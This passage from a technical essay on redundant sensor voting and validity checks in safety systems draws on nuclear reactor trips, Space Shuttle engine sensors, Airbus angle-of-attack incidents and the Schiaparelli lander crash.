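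In this design, six logic circuits each compare one pair of channels. The reactor trips only if both channels in a pair detect a problem with the same quantity. If channel A detects high pressure in the containment building and channel C detects low pressure in a steam generator, the reactor keeps running. If channel D then also detects low pressure in that steam generator, the reactor trips. Operators have only one bypass key for each kind of trip, so they cannot normally bypass the same trip in two channels at once.

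Reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox also had four channels, but a trip signal based on one quantity in one channel could combine with a signal based on a different quantity in another. This helps when the sensors for one quantity have failed, because readings of other quantities can complete the vote in the same emergency. It also lets two unrelated false readings shut down the reactor.

In the late 1980s the owners of these reactors disagreed with the NRC about what to do with a channel that they could not repair quickly, for example because its sensor was inaccessible while the reactor was running. The NRC wanted them to put the channel in the tripped state after 48 hours, which would leave 1oo3. The owners wanted to keep it bypassed, which would leave 2oo3. *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989), written on the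 owners' behalf, estimated how each choice would affect the risk of a core melt.

The expected rate of spurious trips was 0.29 per reactor-year with the channel bypassed, all caused by mistakes during testing, and 0.73 with it tripped. Testing mistakes would account for 0.50 of the 0.73, because technicians would have to reset the channel before each weekly test of the trip breakers and trip it again afterwards. The other 0.23 would come from false trips in a second channel. Four reactors had recorded five such single-channel trips between 1984 and May 1989, from causes such as signal spikes, loose connections and failed power supplies. None had shut down a reactor, because no other channel tripped at the same time. The 0.23 is probably slightly high, since it counts false trips in all four channels and only three would remain untripped.

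The analysis assigned each spurious trip a 3.7 in ten million chance of leading to a core melt. Tripping the failed channel made a missed demand less likely at the Davis-Besse plant, but missed demands were already so improbable there that the extra spurious trips mattered more. The estimated core-melt risk from the trip system was 1.1 in ten million per reactor-year with the channel bypassed and 2.7 in ten million with it tripped. At the Oconee plant, the choice made no difference to the chance of a missed demand, because most of that chance came from breaker failures.

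The owners had a commercial interest in avoiding shutdowns, and probabilities this small depend heavily on the model. Their argument also holds only if the protection is already very reliable. In the 2oo3 example, bypassing a channel raises missed demands to 6.6%, so tripping the channel could easily be the better choice.

The simple formulas also leave out a lot. They predict centuries between spurious trips, even when they include common causes, but monthly instrument testing alone caused about one every two years at these reactors. The comparison is rough because a reactor trip system has far more parts than three sensors, but adding channels also adds tests and opportunities for mistakes.

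### The Space Shuttle's fuel sensors

For the Space Shuttle's main engines, both kinds of error were dangerous. The engines burned hydrogen and oxygen from an external tank. If the hydrogen ran out first, the pumps could spin faster and faster until the engines caught fire or exploded. If the engines shut down too early, the crew might not reach orbit. *STS-114*, a NASA case study (Ransom, 2012), describes four sensors near the bottom of the hydrogen tank that served as a backup against running out of fuel.

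Each sensor contained a platinum wire whose electrical resistance fell when liquid hydrogen covered it, and the electronics turned this into a reading of "wet" or "dry". The software discarded the first dry reading in case that sensor was faulty, then shut down the engines when at least two of the other three also read dry. Shutdown therefore required three dry readings out of four (3oo4). The system could tolerate two sensors that falsely read dry, but only one that was stuck on wet.

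A broken circuit gave a wet reading, so the fault would leave the engines running. This is the opposite of the usual fail-safe arrangement, in which a broken wire causes a trip. The design reduced the risk of an early shutdown but let broken circuits disable the protection.

NASA's launch rules required all four sensors to work. On 13 July 2005, as the Shuttle Discovery prepared for the first flight since the loss of Columbia, one sensor kept reading wet when engineers simulated an empty tank, and NASA called off the launch. After engineers drained the tank, a second sensor failed a similar test and read wet for about three hours. If two sensors had stuck on wet during a flight, only two could have read dry, and the system needed three.

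Engineers had not established the cause after weeks of investigation, but they suspected that extreme cold, or heating inside the electronics, had interrupted the circuits. Before launch, NASA had tested the sensors in liquid nitrogen at −320°F because liquid hydrogen, at −423°F, was more hazardous to handle. If cold was the cause, additional sensors of the same design would have had the same weakness.

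### Mid-value selection

A controller that continuously adjusts a valve or an aircraft's rudder needs a number, not a yes-or-no vote. With three sensors, it can use the middle reading. Suppose three transducers on the Nicola's oil line read 250, 248 and 0 kPa. Their average is 166 kPa, low enough to slow the engine, but the middle value is 248 kPa. The middle value always stays within the range of the two good readings, however wrong the third is.

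Comparing the middle of three pressure readings with a trip setpoint has the same effect as 2oo3 voting, because the middle reading is below 160 kPa exactly when at least two of the three are.

Operators can also use the middle value to find the faulty sensor. Dowell (2021), in *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value*, gives the example of an alarm that sounds when a sensor differs from the middle value by more than 5% for more than five minutes. Technicians then repair the sensor within 72 hours, while the controller keeps using the middle value.

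Some plants use the same three sensors to control a process and to trip it. This saves equipment, but sensor faults can then affect both functions. If two sensors drift in the same direction, the controller can push the process into danger without the trip system responding. Dowell modelled this arrangement with three kinds of sensor failure and occasional calibration errors that affected two or three sensors together. The sensors would miss about 0.056% of demands, which Dowell considered acceptable for functions with low or moderate safety requirements. The result assumes that monitoring detects most drift and that repairs take no more than 72 hours. After a trip, the controller must stop adjusting its valve, because it could otherwise respond to the fall in flow by signalling the valve to reopen.

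Two faulty sensors could defeat voting in the Shuttle's flight control system. The original software took the middle value from three sensors, such as the gyroscopes that measured rotation, and kept a fourth on standby (Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider, *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance*). If one sensor differed too much from the others, the software replaced it with the fourth.

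In steady flight the correct reading was close to zero, so a sensor that had failed at zero looked normal. If two failed this way, the middle value stayed at zero even when the vehicle began to turn. The third sensor, which still worked, then differed from the other two, so the software rejected it. The fourth sensor replaced it and was rejected for the same reason. Analysis showed that the vehicle could then become unstable during ascent or re-entry.

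NASA changed the software to use all four sensors and choose between the two middle readings. If two sensors are stuck at zero and the other two are good, one of the middle readings is always good. The first version could switch abruptly between the middle readings, and in simulations with two failed sensors the switching made the thrusters use up to four times as much propellant. A later version chose the larger middle reading and kept using that signal unless the other became significantly more active.

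Using five sensors would have been simpler. The middle of five readings stays within the range of the good ones even after two sensors fail, so the system would not have needed to identify the faulty sensors. NASA never seriously considered this for the Shuttle because of the weight and cost, but Boykin and colleagues wondered whether the repeated redesigns and testing had cost as much.

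## How can a system tell that a reading is invalid?

Voting can stop one faulty channel from tripping a plant, and it works better if the logic can also detect the fault. AREVA NP's *U.S. EPR Digital Protection System* describes the protection system for a US version of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor. The system normally uses two-out-of-four (2oo4) voting. If the electronics detect a fault in one channel, they exclude that channel and switch to two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, so a false signal from the faulty channel no longer counts towards a trip.

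Engineers have several ways to check a reading. Each depends on an assumption about how real measurements behave, so it misses any fault that fits the assumption.

### Range limits

Many industrial instruments send their readings as an electric current of between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). Analog Devices' *Functional safety doesn't end at the field instrument* explains that 4 mA represents 0% of the measuring range and 20 mA represents 100%. On a pressure transducer that covers 0 to 400 kPa, each milliamp above 4 mA represents 25 kPa. The FMG Nicola's normal oil pressure of 250 kPa would produce 14 mA, and its shutdown setpoint of 160 kPa would produce 10.4 mA. Because zero pressure still produces 4 mA, the logic can distinguish an empty pipe from a disconnected cable, which produces no current.

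NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, standardised the use of currents outside this range in its recommendation NE 43. *NAMUR basic information*, published by the automation equipment maker Beckhoff, gives the limits in the 2003 edition. The middle column converts them for the 400 kPa transducer.

| Current | Equivalent pressure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | −10 kPa or less | Fault |
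| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | −5 to 412.5 kPa | Measurement |
| 21 mA or more | 425 kPa or more | Fault |

The gaps between the bands make it harder for a small electrical error to turn a measurement into a fault signal. A transmitter must signal a fault with a current well inside the fault bands, at 3.2 to 3.5 mA or 21.5 to 22.8 mA, according to the electronics website Test & Measurement Tips. The latest edition also introduces a safety margin for the control systems that receive the signal, according to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021).

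The bands let a transmitter signal whether the pressure is too high to measure or the transmitter has a fault. The output of one manufacturer's pressure transducers stops at 20.8 mA when the pressure exceeds their range, but goes to 22.5 mA when they detect an internal fault. At 20.8 mA, the logic still receives a very high reading, so a high-pressure trip will work.

This helps only if engineers configure the receiving logic to use the bands. Emerson's *Safety Instrumented System Diagnostics to Prevent, Not Initiate Safety Trips* (2012) reports an incident described by William Goble, a safety consultant. A transmitter signalled a fault by sending 3.6 mA to logic that tripped on low readings. The logic had no setting for fault signals, so it treated the current as a very low measurement and tripped.

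A fault limit set too high can also cause a trip. Sensia's *Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted & AADvance Systems*, a supplier's case study, describes a shutdown at a petroleum complex in the Middle East during the replacement of some pressure switches. To keep the work from tripping the plant, operators had bypassed one of two new transmitters and overridden the pressure value from the other. When they depressurised the line, the second transmitter's current dipped below 4 mA. The input module's fault limit was 4.00 mA instead of 3.60 mA, so it marked the channel as faulty. The override covered the pressure value but not the fault status. With one transmitter bypassed and the other apparently faulty, the logic shut down the plant.

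Sensia reduced the lower limit to 3.60 mA and confirmed in a test that the module accepted 3.79 mA as healthy. The old upper limit of 21.9 mA was too high, so a transmitter that signalled a fault at 21.5 mA would have passed as healthy.

Even with the right limits, a range check cannot catch a transmitter whose output freezes between 4 and 20 mA. The safety equipment assessor exida classes this failure as "dangerous undetected", because the transmitter can no longer signal an emergency and its current stays within the normal range.

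### Rate of change

A temperature or pressure can change only so fast, so a sudden jump suggests a loose wire or a broken sensor. The default limit on such a jump in REXYGEN's *S1OF2*, a software block that selects one of two signals, is 10% of the signal's range within 10 samples.

A limit on how fast a reading can change could have caught the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second. It would have missed the vane on Lion Air flight 610, which was wrong by a constant 21 degrees from the moment engineers installed it. It would also miss a slow drift. If the check uses only the latest samples, it can accept a broken sensor again as soon as the reading settles at its new, false value.

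The more serious problem is that some emergencies are sudden. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a trip that acts when the neutron flux, a measure of the reactor's power, rises too quickly, as it would if the reactor ejected a control rod. A validity check that treated every rapid rise as an instrument fault would discard the evidence of this accident. The check must therefore allow readings to change as fast as they would in any real event, and it will miss any sensor failure that changes the reading more slowly than that.

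### Persistence time

A system can also wait to see whether an abnormal reading lasts. Emerson's *About Temperature Advanced Diagnostics* describes transmitters that wait for several updates before reporting a broken sensor, because lightning or static electricity can briefly produce the same signal. Like the 1.9-second delay on the Nicola's shutdown switch, this filters out short disturbances but not lasting faults.

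If a system takes longer to recognize a sensor fault than to trip, a faulty sensor can cause a trip before the system rejects its reading. *What is NAMUR NE 43 in 4-20mA signal?*, a post on an automation forum, gives four seconds as the time a fault current must last before it counts as a sensor failure. Suppose the Nicola's shutdown had used a 4–20 mA transducer with this rule and a trip delay of 1.9 seconds. A broken wire would take the current from 14 mA to zero, past the trip setpoint at 10.4 mA. The engine would stop after 1.9 seconds, and the logic would identify the sensor failure about two seconds later. The logic could avoid this trip by holding the last good reading while it waits, but the channel would then offer no protection for those four seconds.

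### Frozen signals

Most real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a signal that stays exactly the same for a long time may come from a stuck sensor. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, strongly recommends a "flat line test" to detect such signals in a manual on ocean instruments. The test can catch a frozen transmitter whose reading passes a range check.

The test takes time, however, and an emergency may begin before it is complete. It can also reject a healthy sensor in steady conditions. If a 12-bit converter divides a range of 400 kPa into 4,096 steps, each step is about 0.1 kPa, and smaller fluctuations disappear. Electrical noise in the wiring can make a stuck sensor's signal fluctuate, which hides the fault. The test is useless for a pressure switch like the Nicola's, which should give the same signal for years. Technicians have to test a switch by changing the pressure on it.

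### Comparison with another channel

Comparing two sensors can reveal constant errors, drift and frozen signals, whatever the cause. It would have revealed the faults on both 737 MAX aircraft and on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Designers usually add a persistence time, because two good sensors may respond to a change at slightly different speeds. REXYGEN's block, for instance, applies its deviation test over five samples by default.

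The comparison fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way. In the Sensia case, the new transmitters shared a line of tubing with the old switches, and a blockage in shared tubing can give every instrument on it the same false pressure. With only two sensors, a disagreement also does not show which one is wrong.

Sensors sometimes disagree because conditions differ between them. The EPR design has 72 neutron detectors inside the core, in 12 strings of six. From each string, the protection system calculates how close the fuel is to overheating from steam forming on its surface. It normally acts on the second-worst of the 12 results, so one false value cannot trip the reactor. But a control rod that drops into one part of the core can create a real local difference. If the system detects a dropped rod or an uneven power distribution, it also compares the worst result with a separate setpoint.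 A single outlying value can then cause a trip, because the dropped rod or uneven power is independent evidence that the value may be true.

### Comparison with a physical model

A system can also check a reading against other kinds of measurement. On flight 1951, the barometric altitude of about 2,000 feet was inconsistent with a radio height of −8 feet. This check could have worked even if both radio altimeters had failed in the same way, because barometric altitude comes from air pressure, not a radio signal. Boeing has since developed plausibility monitors for the 737's angle of attack.

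The model depends on other sensors, and if one of them fails, the check may reject a good reading. The model's equations also apply only under certain conditions. The EPR's protection system calculates the core's heat output from the temperature, pressure and flow of the cooling water. If the water leaving the core starts to boil, temperature and pressure no longer determine how much energy it carries, and the calculation becomes invalid. The designers therefore added a trip that acts when the water gets too close to boiling.

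Checking a reading against past records is less reliable than checking it against what is physically possible. NOAA requires ocean data to pass a "climatology test", which checks whether a value is normal for the place and season. Human reviewers work alongside NOAA's automated checks and can restore a real but record-breaking value. An automatic trip leaves no time for human review, and real emergencies are also rare in past records.

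### What to do with an invalid reading

Once a check has rejected a reading, the logic can count it as a vote to trip, count it as a vote not to trip, or drop the channel. *Technologies for configuring voting blocks associated with a process control system* (2023), a US patent, gives the example of a 2oo3 system in which one channel is normal, one votes to trip and one is bad. The plant stops if the bad channel counts as a vote to trip and keeps running if it counts as normal. If the logic drops the bad channel, the plant stops under 1oo2 voting, where either remaining channel can trip it, but keeps running under 2oo2, where both must vote to trip. The same choice between 1oo2 and 2oo2 arises when technicians bypass a channel.

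The patent's logic lets engineers treat successive faults differently, for example by counting the first bad reading as normal and the second as a vote to trip. Engineers also choose whether the plant trips when too few valid channels remain to reach the required number of votes.

In the EPR design, AREVA NP always favoured action for reactor shutdown. For other safety equipment, such as the valves that close off the steam lines, it decided case by case and favoured inaction wherever a false activation could endanger the plant. The last column below shows what would happen if every invalid reading counted as a vote to trip.

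| Invalid channels | EPR rule favouring action | EPR rule favouring inaction | Each invalid channel votes to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2oo4 | 2oo4 | 2oo4 |
| 1 | 2oo3 | 2oo3 | 1oo3 |
| 2 | 1oo2 | 2oo2 | Acts at once |
| 3 or 4 | Acts at once | Never acts | Acts at once |

The rule favouring inaction has the same effect as counting each invalid channel as a vote not to trip. The rule favouring action is a compromise. It drops the first two invalid channels, so two sensor faults alone do not stop the reactor, but either remaining channel can then trip it by itself.

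A system with many sensors can also change its trip setpoint when some of them become invalid. One EPR trip uses the 72 neutron detectors to estimate the most intense heating in the fuel. As detectors become invalid, the system switches between six setpoints, and AREVA NP describes the replacement values as more conservative. If too many detectors are invalid, the reactor trips.

Some equipment gives priority to avoiding false alarms. The manual for a Bently Nevada vibration monitor describes a function, "Timed OK/Channel Defeat", that stops faulty sensor wiring from causing them. Whether the logic trips on a detected fault also affects how assessors classify that fault. In a report on ABB temperature transmitters, exida classed the faults that the transmitters signal under NE 43 as "dangerous detected" because it assumed that the logic did not trip automatically on them. If the logic did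 trip, the same faults would shut down the plant but would not leave it unprotected.

### The engine shutdown on STS-51-F

The Space Shuttle's main engines combined a range check with a rule for dropping invalid sensors. Overheating in the turbine that drove each engine's high-pressure fuel pump could be a sign of imminent catastrophe. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle With and Without Fuel* (Howell, 1987) describes how the engine's computer handled the turbine's two temperature sensors.

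A sensor voted to shut down the engine if its reading stayed above a limit, called the redline, for at least 40 milliseconds. If the reading exceeded 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 2,440°F or 1,340°C), the computer treated it as impossible and permanently disqualified the sensor. While both sensors were valid, a shutdown required both votes. After the computer disqualified one, the other could shut down the engine alone. If it disqualified both, the engine kept running without this protection.

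The Shuttle Challenger lifted off on mission STS-51-F on 29 July 1985 with seven people aboard. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the sequence of failures and labels each turbine's sensors A and B.

| Seconds after lift-off | Engine | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | Sensor A shows signs of failing and then begins to drift |
| 221 | 1 | Sensor B fails |
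| 343 | 1 | Sensor A crosses the redline and the engine shuts down |
| 493 | 3 | Sensor B crosses the redline |
| 496 | 3 | Sensor B exceeds 2,900 °R |

Engine 1 was healthy, and all its other measurements appeared satisfactory. The Shuttle continued on two engines towards a lower orbit than planned, the first such abort in the programme. The crew burned about 4,100 pounds of manoeuvring-system propellant to help reach that orbit.

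Sensor A on engine 3 was still reading normally, so the false vote from sensor B was not enough to shut the engine down. But one more sensor fault would have done so, and another engine had already shut down. NASA disabled automatic shutdown on both remaining engines, which removed the risk of a second false shutdown but also the protection against real overheating. Challenger reached orbit, and the crew later raised the orbit with three more burns. The mission ran a day longer than planned, but one experiment got only four of its eight planned engine burns because of the lost altitude and propellant.

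The failures had a common cause. The Los Angeles Times article *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reported that the engines' manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had known about the problem for almost two years. Each sensor contained a platinum wire that had to be thin enough to respond quickly but strong enough to survive the heat. In test firings in 1983, sensors had read about 3,000°F, and when engineers opened a faulty one, they found the wire broken.

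Investigators first suspected vibration, but samples they broke with sound waves did not match the failed wires. The cause was the manufacturing process, in which workers joined parts of the sensor at about 1,970°F, which weakened the platinum. Rocketdyne lowered the temperature to 1,800°F and made other changes by the spring of 1984, then spent much of the following year testing. The new sensors first flew on the mission after STS-51-F.

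The platinum temperature sensors also tended to fail in the direction that causes a shutdown. Platinum's electrical resistance rises with temperature, but it also rises when the wire cracks, so a cracking wire can look like one that is getting hotter. In the hydrogen sensors in the Shuttle's external tank, by contrast, a broken circuit kept the engines running.

### Howell's estimate of the risk

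Two years later, Howell, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, assessed whether the temperature sensors prevented more harm than they caused. The records showed 26 failures of the older type, Model 71. The computer disqualified the sensor immediately in 22 of them. In the other four, the reading stayed between the redline and the 2,900 °R limit long enough to register a false vote, then jumped above that limit.

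Howell listed 12 possible combinations of sensor failures and real overheating in one engine, and calculated the probability of each during a 520-second burn. The same two sensor faults could shut down a healthy engine or leave it running, depending on which came first. If the computer disqualified one sensor and the other later cast a false vote for shutdown, the engine shut down, as engine 1 had. If the false vote came first, the engine kept running because the second sensor had not voted for shutdown. The computer would then disqualify the first sensor when its reading passed 2,900 °R, and if the second sensor also went straight out of range, the engine would continue without protection.

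Howell estimated the chance of real overheating from 687 engine firings, five of which ended in a fuel-turbine overtemperature of a kind that could happen in flight. The estimate was 1.1% per engine in a full-length burn, or 3.3% for a flight with three engines.

| Risk per flight | Model 71 | Model 81 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a healthy engine | 0.11% | 0.016% |
| Undetected overheating, with sensors | 0.0016% | 0.0002% |
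| Undetected overheating, without sensors | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Howell's text gives the chance that both sensors on an engine cast false votes as 5.84 in a million, but the exponent is a misprint. Only 5.84 in 100,000 fits the tables and the total for false shutdowns.

If a false shutdown is as bad as undetected overheating, the older sensors reduced the combined risk by a factor of 29 and the newer ones by a factor of 199. Howell therefore strongly recommended flying with the protection switched on. Treating the two as equally bad probably understates the benefit, because Challenger survived its false shutdown, while an overheating turbine could have destroyed the engine.

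The estimates for false shutdowns are less certain. The newer sensor had failed only twice and had never produced a false vote, so Howell assumed that the same proportion of its failures would produce false votes as for the older sensor. The model also treated sensor failures as independent. Howell checked the calculation by simulating 60 million engine firings, but the simulation used the same assumptions, so it could confirm only the mathematics.

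STS-51-F is some reason to doubt that the sensor failures were independent. At the older sensor's average failure rate, three or more of the six fuel-turbine sensors on a Shuttle would fail together on only about one flight in 450, but this happened on the 19th flight. Howell's figure of 0.11% likewise implies only a 2% chance of a false shutdown in the first 19 flights, if all of them carried the older sensor. One flight can't establish the true rate, but weakened wires in sensors made by the same process are a plausible common cause.

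### Drifting through the trip region

NASA had set the limit for impossible readings above the redline, so if a sensor's reading rose as it failed, it had to pass through the range that called for a shutdown before it reached the range that the computer rejected. The Los Angeles Times reported that the highest safe temperature was 1,300°F, which would make the shutdown range about 1,100°F wide. To cross it in under 40 milliseconds, a reading would have to rise by more than 28,000°F per second. A cleanly snapped wire could make a reading rise that fast, and most of the failed sensors' readings did. A slower failure looked like an overheating turbine until the reading became impossible, which took three seconds on engine 3.

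Lowering the 2,900 °R limit would have narrowed the region but increased the risk of disqualifying a sensor that was correctly measuring extreme heat. A persistence time of more than three seconds would have outlasted the false vote on engine 3, but it would also have let an overheating turbine run for that long. A rate limit would probably have missed sensor A on engine 1, which had been drifting for minutes, and by then there was no working sensor B to compare it with.

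The remaining option is to check the reading against the engine's other measurements, which appeared satisfactory throughout. Sensor A showed the first signs of failure 223 seconds before it shut down the engine, so there was time to expose the drift by comparing its readings with a model of the engine. But the redline logic used only the two temperature sensors.

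## How do voting and validity checks themselves fail?

A validity check can accept a false reading or reject a true one, and a vote can select a false one. In four accidents between 2008 and 2023, involving two airliners and two spacecraft, the computers acted on a false value even though a correct measurement was available on board.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries.

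The A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which turn sensor signals into values such as airspeed and angle of attack. Two minutes before the nose dropped, unit 1 began to send spikes, or short bursts of false values, while the other two units worked normally. The unit's processor was probably labelling one quantity's value as another, so a correct value for something else was sent as an angle of attack. The investigators could not establish what had started this. None of the unit's self-tests covered this kind of error in the air data, so it sent the false angles marked as valid.

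The flight control computers compared the three angles every 40 milliseconds. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. As soon as angle 1 or 2 crossed the threshold, they switched to the last good value for 1.2 seconds, to have a safe value while checking whether the deviation lasted.

This dealt with most faults. A single short spike was over before the hold ended, and a lasting error led to rejection after one second, also before the hold ended. But if the computers had not rejected a unit by then, they took the average of angles 1 and 2 and used it once without any further check. On flight 72, unit 1 sent one spike that started the hold and another that was present when it ended. The ATSB describes a simulation in which Airbus reproduced the dive with roughly these values:

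| Time since the first spike began | Angle 1 | Angle 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (unchecked average) |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean that the aircraft was about to stall. The computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, by 10 degrees. Four degrees came from the stall protection and six from a function that stops the nose from rising at high speed.

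The dive was prolonged by another safeguard, a limit on how fast the computers let their value for the angle change. The limit normally reduced the effect of a sudden false jump. The computers did not apply it to the unchecked average, but they applied it afterwards, so the false value could fall only slowly. The spike in the simulation lasted 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

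The computers also had a validity check that switched off the stall protection if the angle they were using was below −10° or above 30°, but 26° passed the check. Under that rule, a spike above about 58° would have done less harm, because the average would have exceeded 30° and the computers would have switched off the protection, removing its share of the elevator movement.

Redundant computers did not help either, because the weakness was in the algorithm they all had to implement. Each computer had two channels that calculated the same commands, with software that different teams had written from the same specification. Because the channels sampled the angles at slightly different times, their results briefly disagreed, and the computer controlling the elevators handed over to another. That computer used the same algorithm and data, and the nose dropped again less than three minutes after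 the first dive.

### Why the A330 held old values

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to correct a different failure of voting. Two of the A330's three angle-of-attack sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, so the middle value is wrong too. On a test flight in December 1991, such a disagreement made the computers reject the left sensor, which was correct. The algorithm on that flight came from the A320 and had no hold.

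Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The company considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new reading when the hold ended. This was a reasonable precaution against stale data, but it meant that a spike could get through at that moment. European regulators told the ATSB that they would not generally look closely at such a change.

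Airbus's safety assessment considered spikes. The company knew they occurred on many flights, but in its experience very few occurred on any one flight. It concluded that no fault in a single unit could cause a false nose-down command.

The A330 and its sister model, the A340, flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009 without another such event. This is limited evidence that the filter was sound, because a service record tests a filter only against the faults that occur. The fault in unit 1 was known to have happened only three times in 128 million hours of unit operation, so the filter had almost never been tested against it.

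The accident rate was still within the legal limit. Airbus had classed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract as "hazardous", which meant it could occur up to once in ten million flight hours. One event in 28 million hours meets that limit but is about 36 times the rate Airbus had set as its own target, one in a billion hours. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

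Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off a unit with this fault. Its permanent fix removed the hold and added more comparisons between the three angles (ATSB, 2011). The new software also monitors each angle for oscillation, and if a unit fails this test, the software rejects it for the rest of the flight. Repeated short spikes can therefore cause a unit to be rejected even if none lasts a full second.

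### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Airbus had identified one way for false angles to cause a nose-down command, in which two units sent similar false values at the same time. Using the manufacturers' failure data, it put the probability of this below one in a billion per flight hour. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors on an A320 failed together because the aircraft had been washed.

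XL Airways Germany was returning the A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, after maintenance and repainting in Perpignan, France. Workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered two of the three. Three days later, on 27 November 2008, the aircraft took off with seven people aboard to check its systems before the handover. At about 32,000 feet the water froze and sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving. According to James Albright's case study, which quotes the French investigators, the sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

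Both were normal angles for cruising flight, so neither a range check nor a comparison would have shown a problem at first. The difficulty came when the true angle changed. The German BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) explains the voting logic on a closely related aircraft, the A321. The computers normally use angles 1 and 2 and reject any unit whose angle differs too much from the mean of all three.

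If the true angle rises to 16 degrees while the frozen sensors stay at 4.2 and 3.8, the mean is 8 degrees. The frozen sensors' readings are about 4 degrees from the mean and the working sensor's is 8 degrees from it, so the working sensor will be the first to cross any rejection threshold.

The crew wanted to confirm that the automatic stall protection worked, which meant slowing down until the protection stopped the angle of attack from increasing. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for the check, but air traffic control had refused the crew's request for manoeuvres earlier in the flight, and the crew fitted the check into their approach to Perpignan.

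| Time (UTC) | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:44:30 | 136 knots | Captain levels off at 3,000 feet |
| 15:44:44 | 123.5 knots | Aircraft reaches the lowest speed that pilots can normally select |
| 15:44:58 | 107 knots | Aircraft reaches the minimum speed that the protection should maintain |
| 15:45:05 | 99 knots | Stall warning sounds |

According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on the French report, the captain pulled the control stick all the way back, expecting the protection to act. It never did, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle. The aircraft also used these frozen angles to calculate the speeds at which the protection should act, so the displayed limits misleadingly fell as the aircraft slowed.

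The stall warning came from the third sensor, which still worked. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully towards nose-up as the aircraft slowed. The flight control system then detected disagreements in the airspeed data and switched to a mode without automatic trim. None of the pilots responded to a message to trim by hand. With the stabiliser in that position and the engines at high power, the nose rose to 57 degrees and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

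The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The investigators also criticised the improvised check, and the pilots would have had much more room to recover at 14,000 feet. But the pilots were relying on the protection to end the manoeuvre, and they had no warning that it was missing.

A comparison with other data had revealed the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another calculated it by subtracting the fuel used from the take-off weight. The results differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The message also did not indicate that the stall protection had failed.

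### Frozen sensors on an Airbus A321

Six years later, the same kind of fault had the opposite effect. On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing from Bilbao, Spain, when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The BFU found that the frozen reading was harmless at first but began to falsely indicate danger as the aircraft gained speed.

An aircraft flying closer to the speed of sound stalls at a smaller angle of attack, so the A321's computers lower the protection threshold as the aircraft accelerates. At 67.5% of the speed of sound, the threshold was 4.2 degrees, and the frozen angle exceeded it. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot was pulling the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000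 feet by pulling the stick all the way back.

About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct angle. A fault message also named sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off that unit if necessary. The crew did so, but it made no difference, so they switched it back on.

The technicians then worked out that the two agreeing sensors might both be frozen. Switching off unit 2 left the computers with too few accepted units to run the stall protection, so it stopped pushing the nose down. By then the pilots had been holding the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour. They landed safely. The following month Airbus told crews to respond to this fault by switching off two of the three units, and European regulators made the procedure mandatory.

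The sensors' manufacturer later examined them with the BFU present and found no damage or contamination that could explain the blockage. Sensors can therefore pass an inspection on the ground and still freeze at the same time in flight. In a research project on flight data, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, also notes recent incidents in which a common cause affected two or more measurements and existing checks did not detect it.

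### The Schiaparelli lander

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, sent to test landing technology for a later mission, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 even though no sensor had broken. *ExoMars 2016*, by the agency's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the crash to the way the lander's software handled a rotation sensor that had reached the limit of its range.

The lander tracked its orientation by adding up a sensor's measurements of how fast it was turning. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag showing that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate.

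Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. If the limit had been 150 degrees per second, for example, assuming rotation at that rate for 15 milliseconds would have added only about 2 degrees. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, which would take 1.1 seconds at that rate, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

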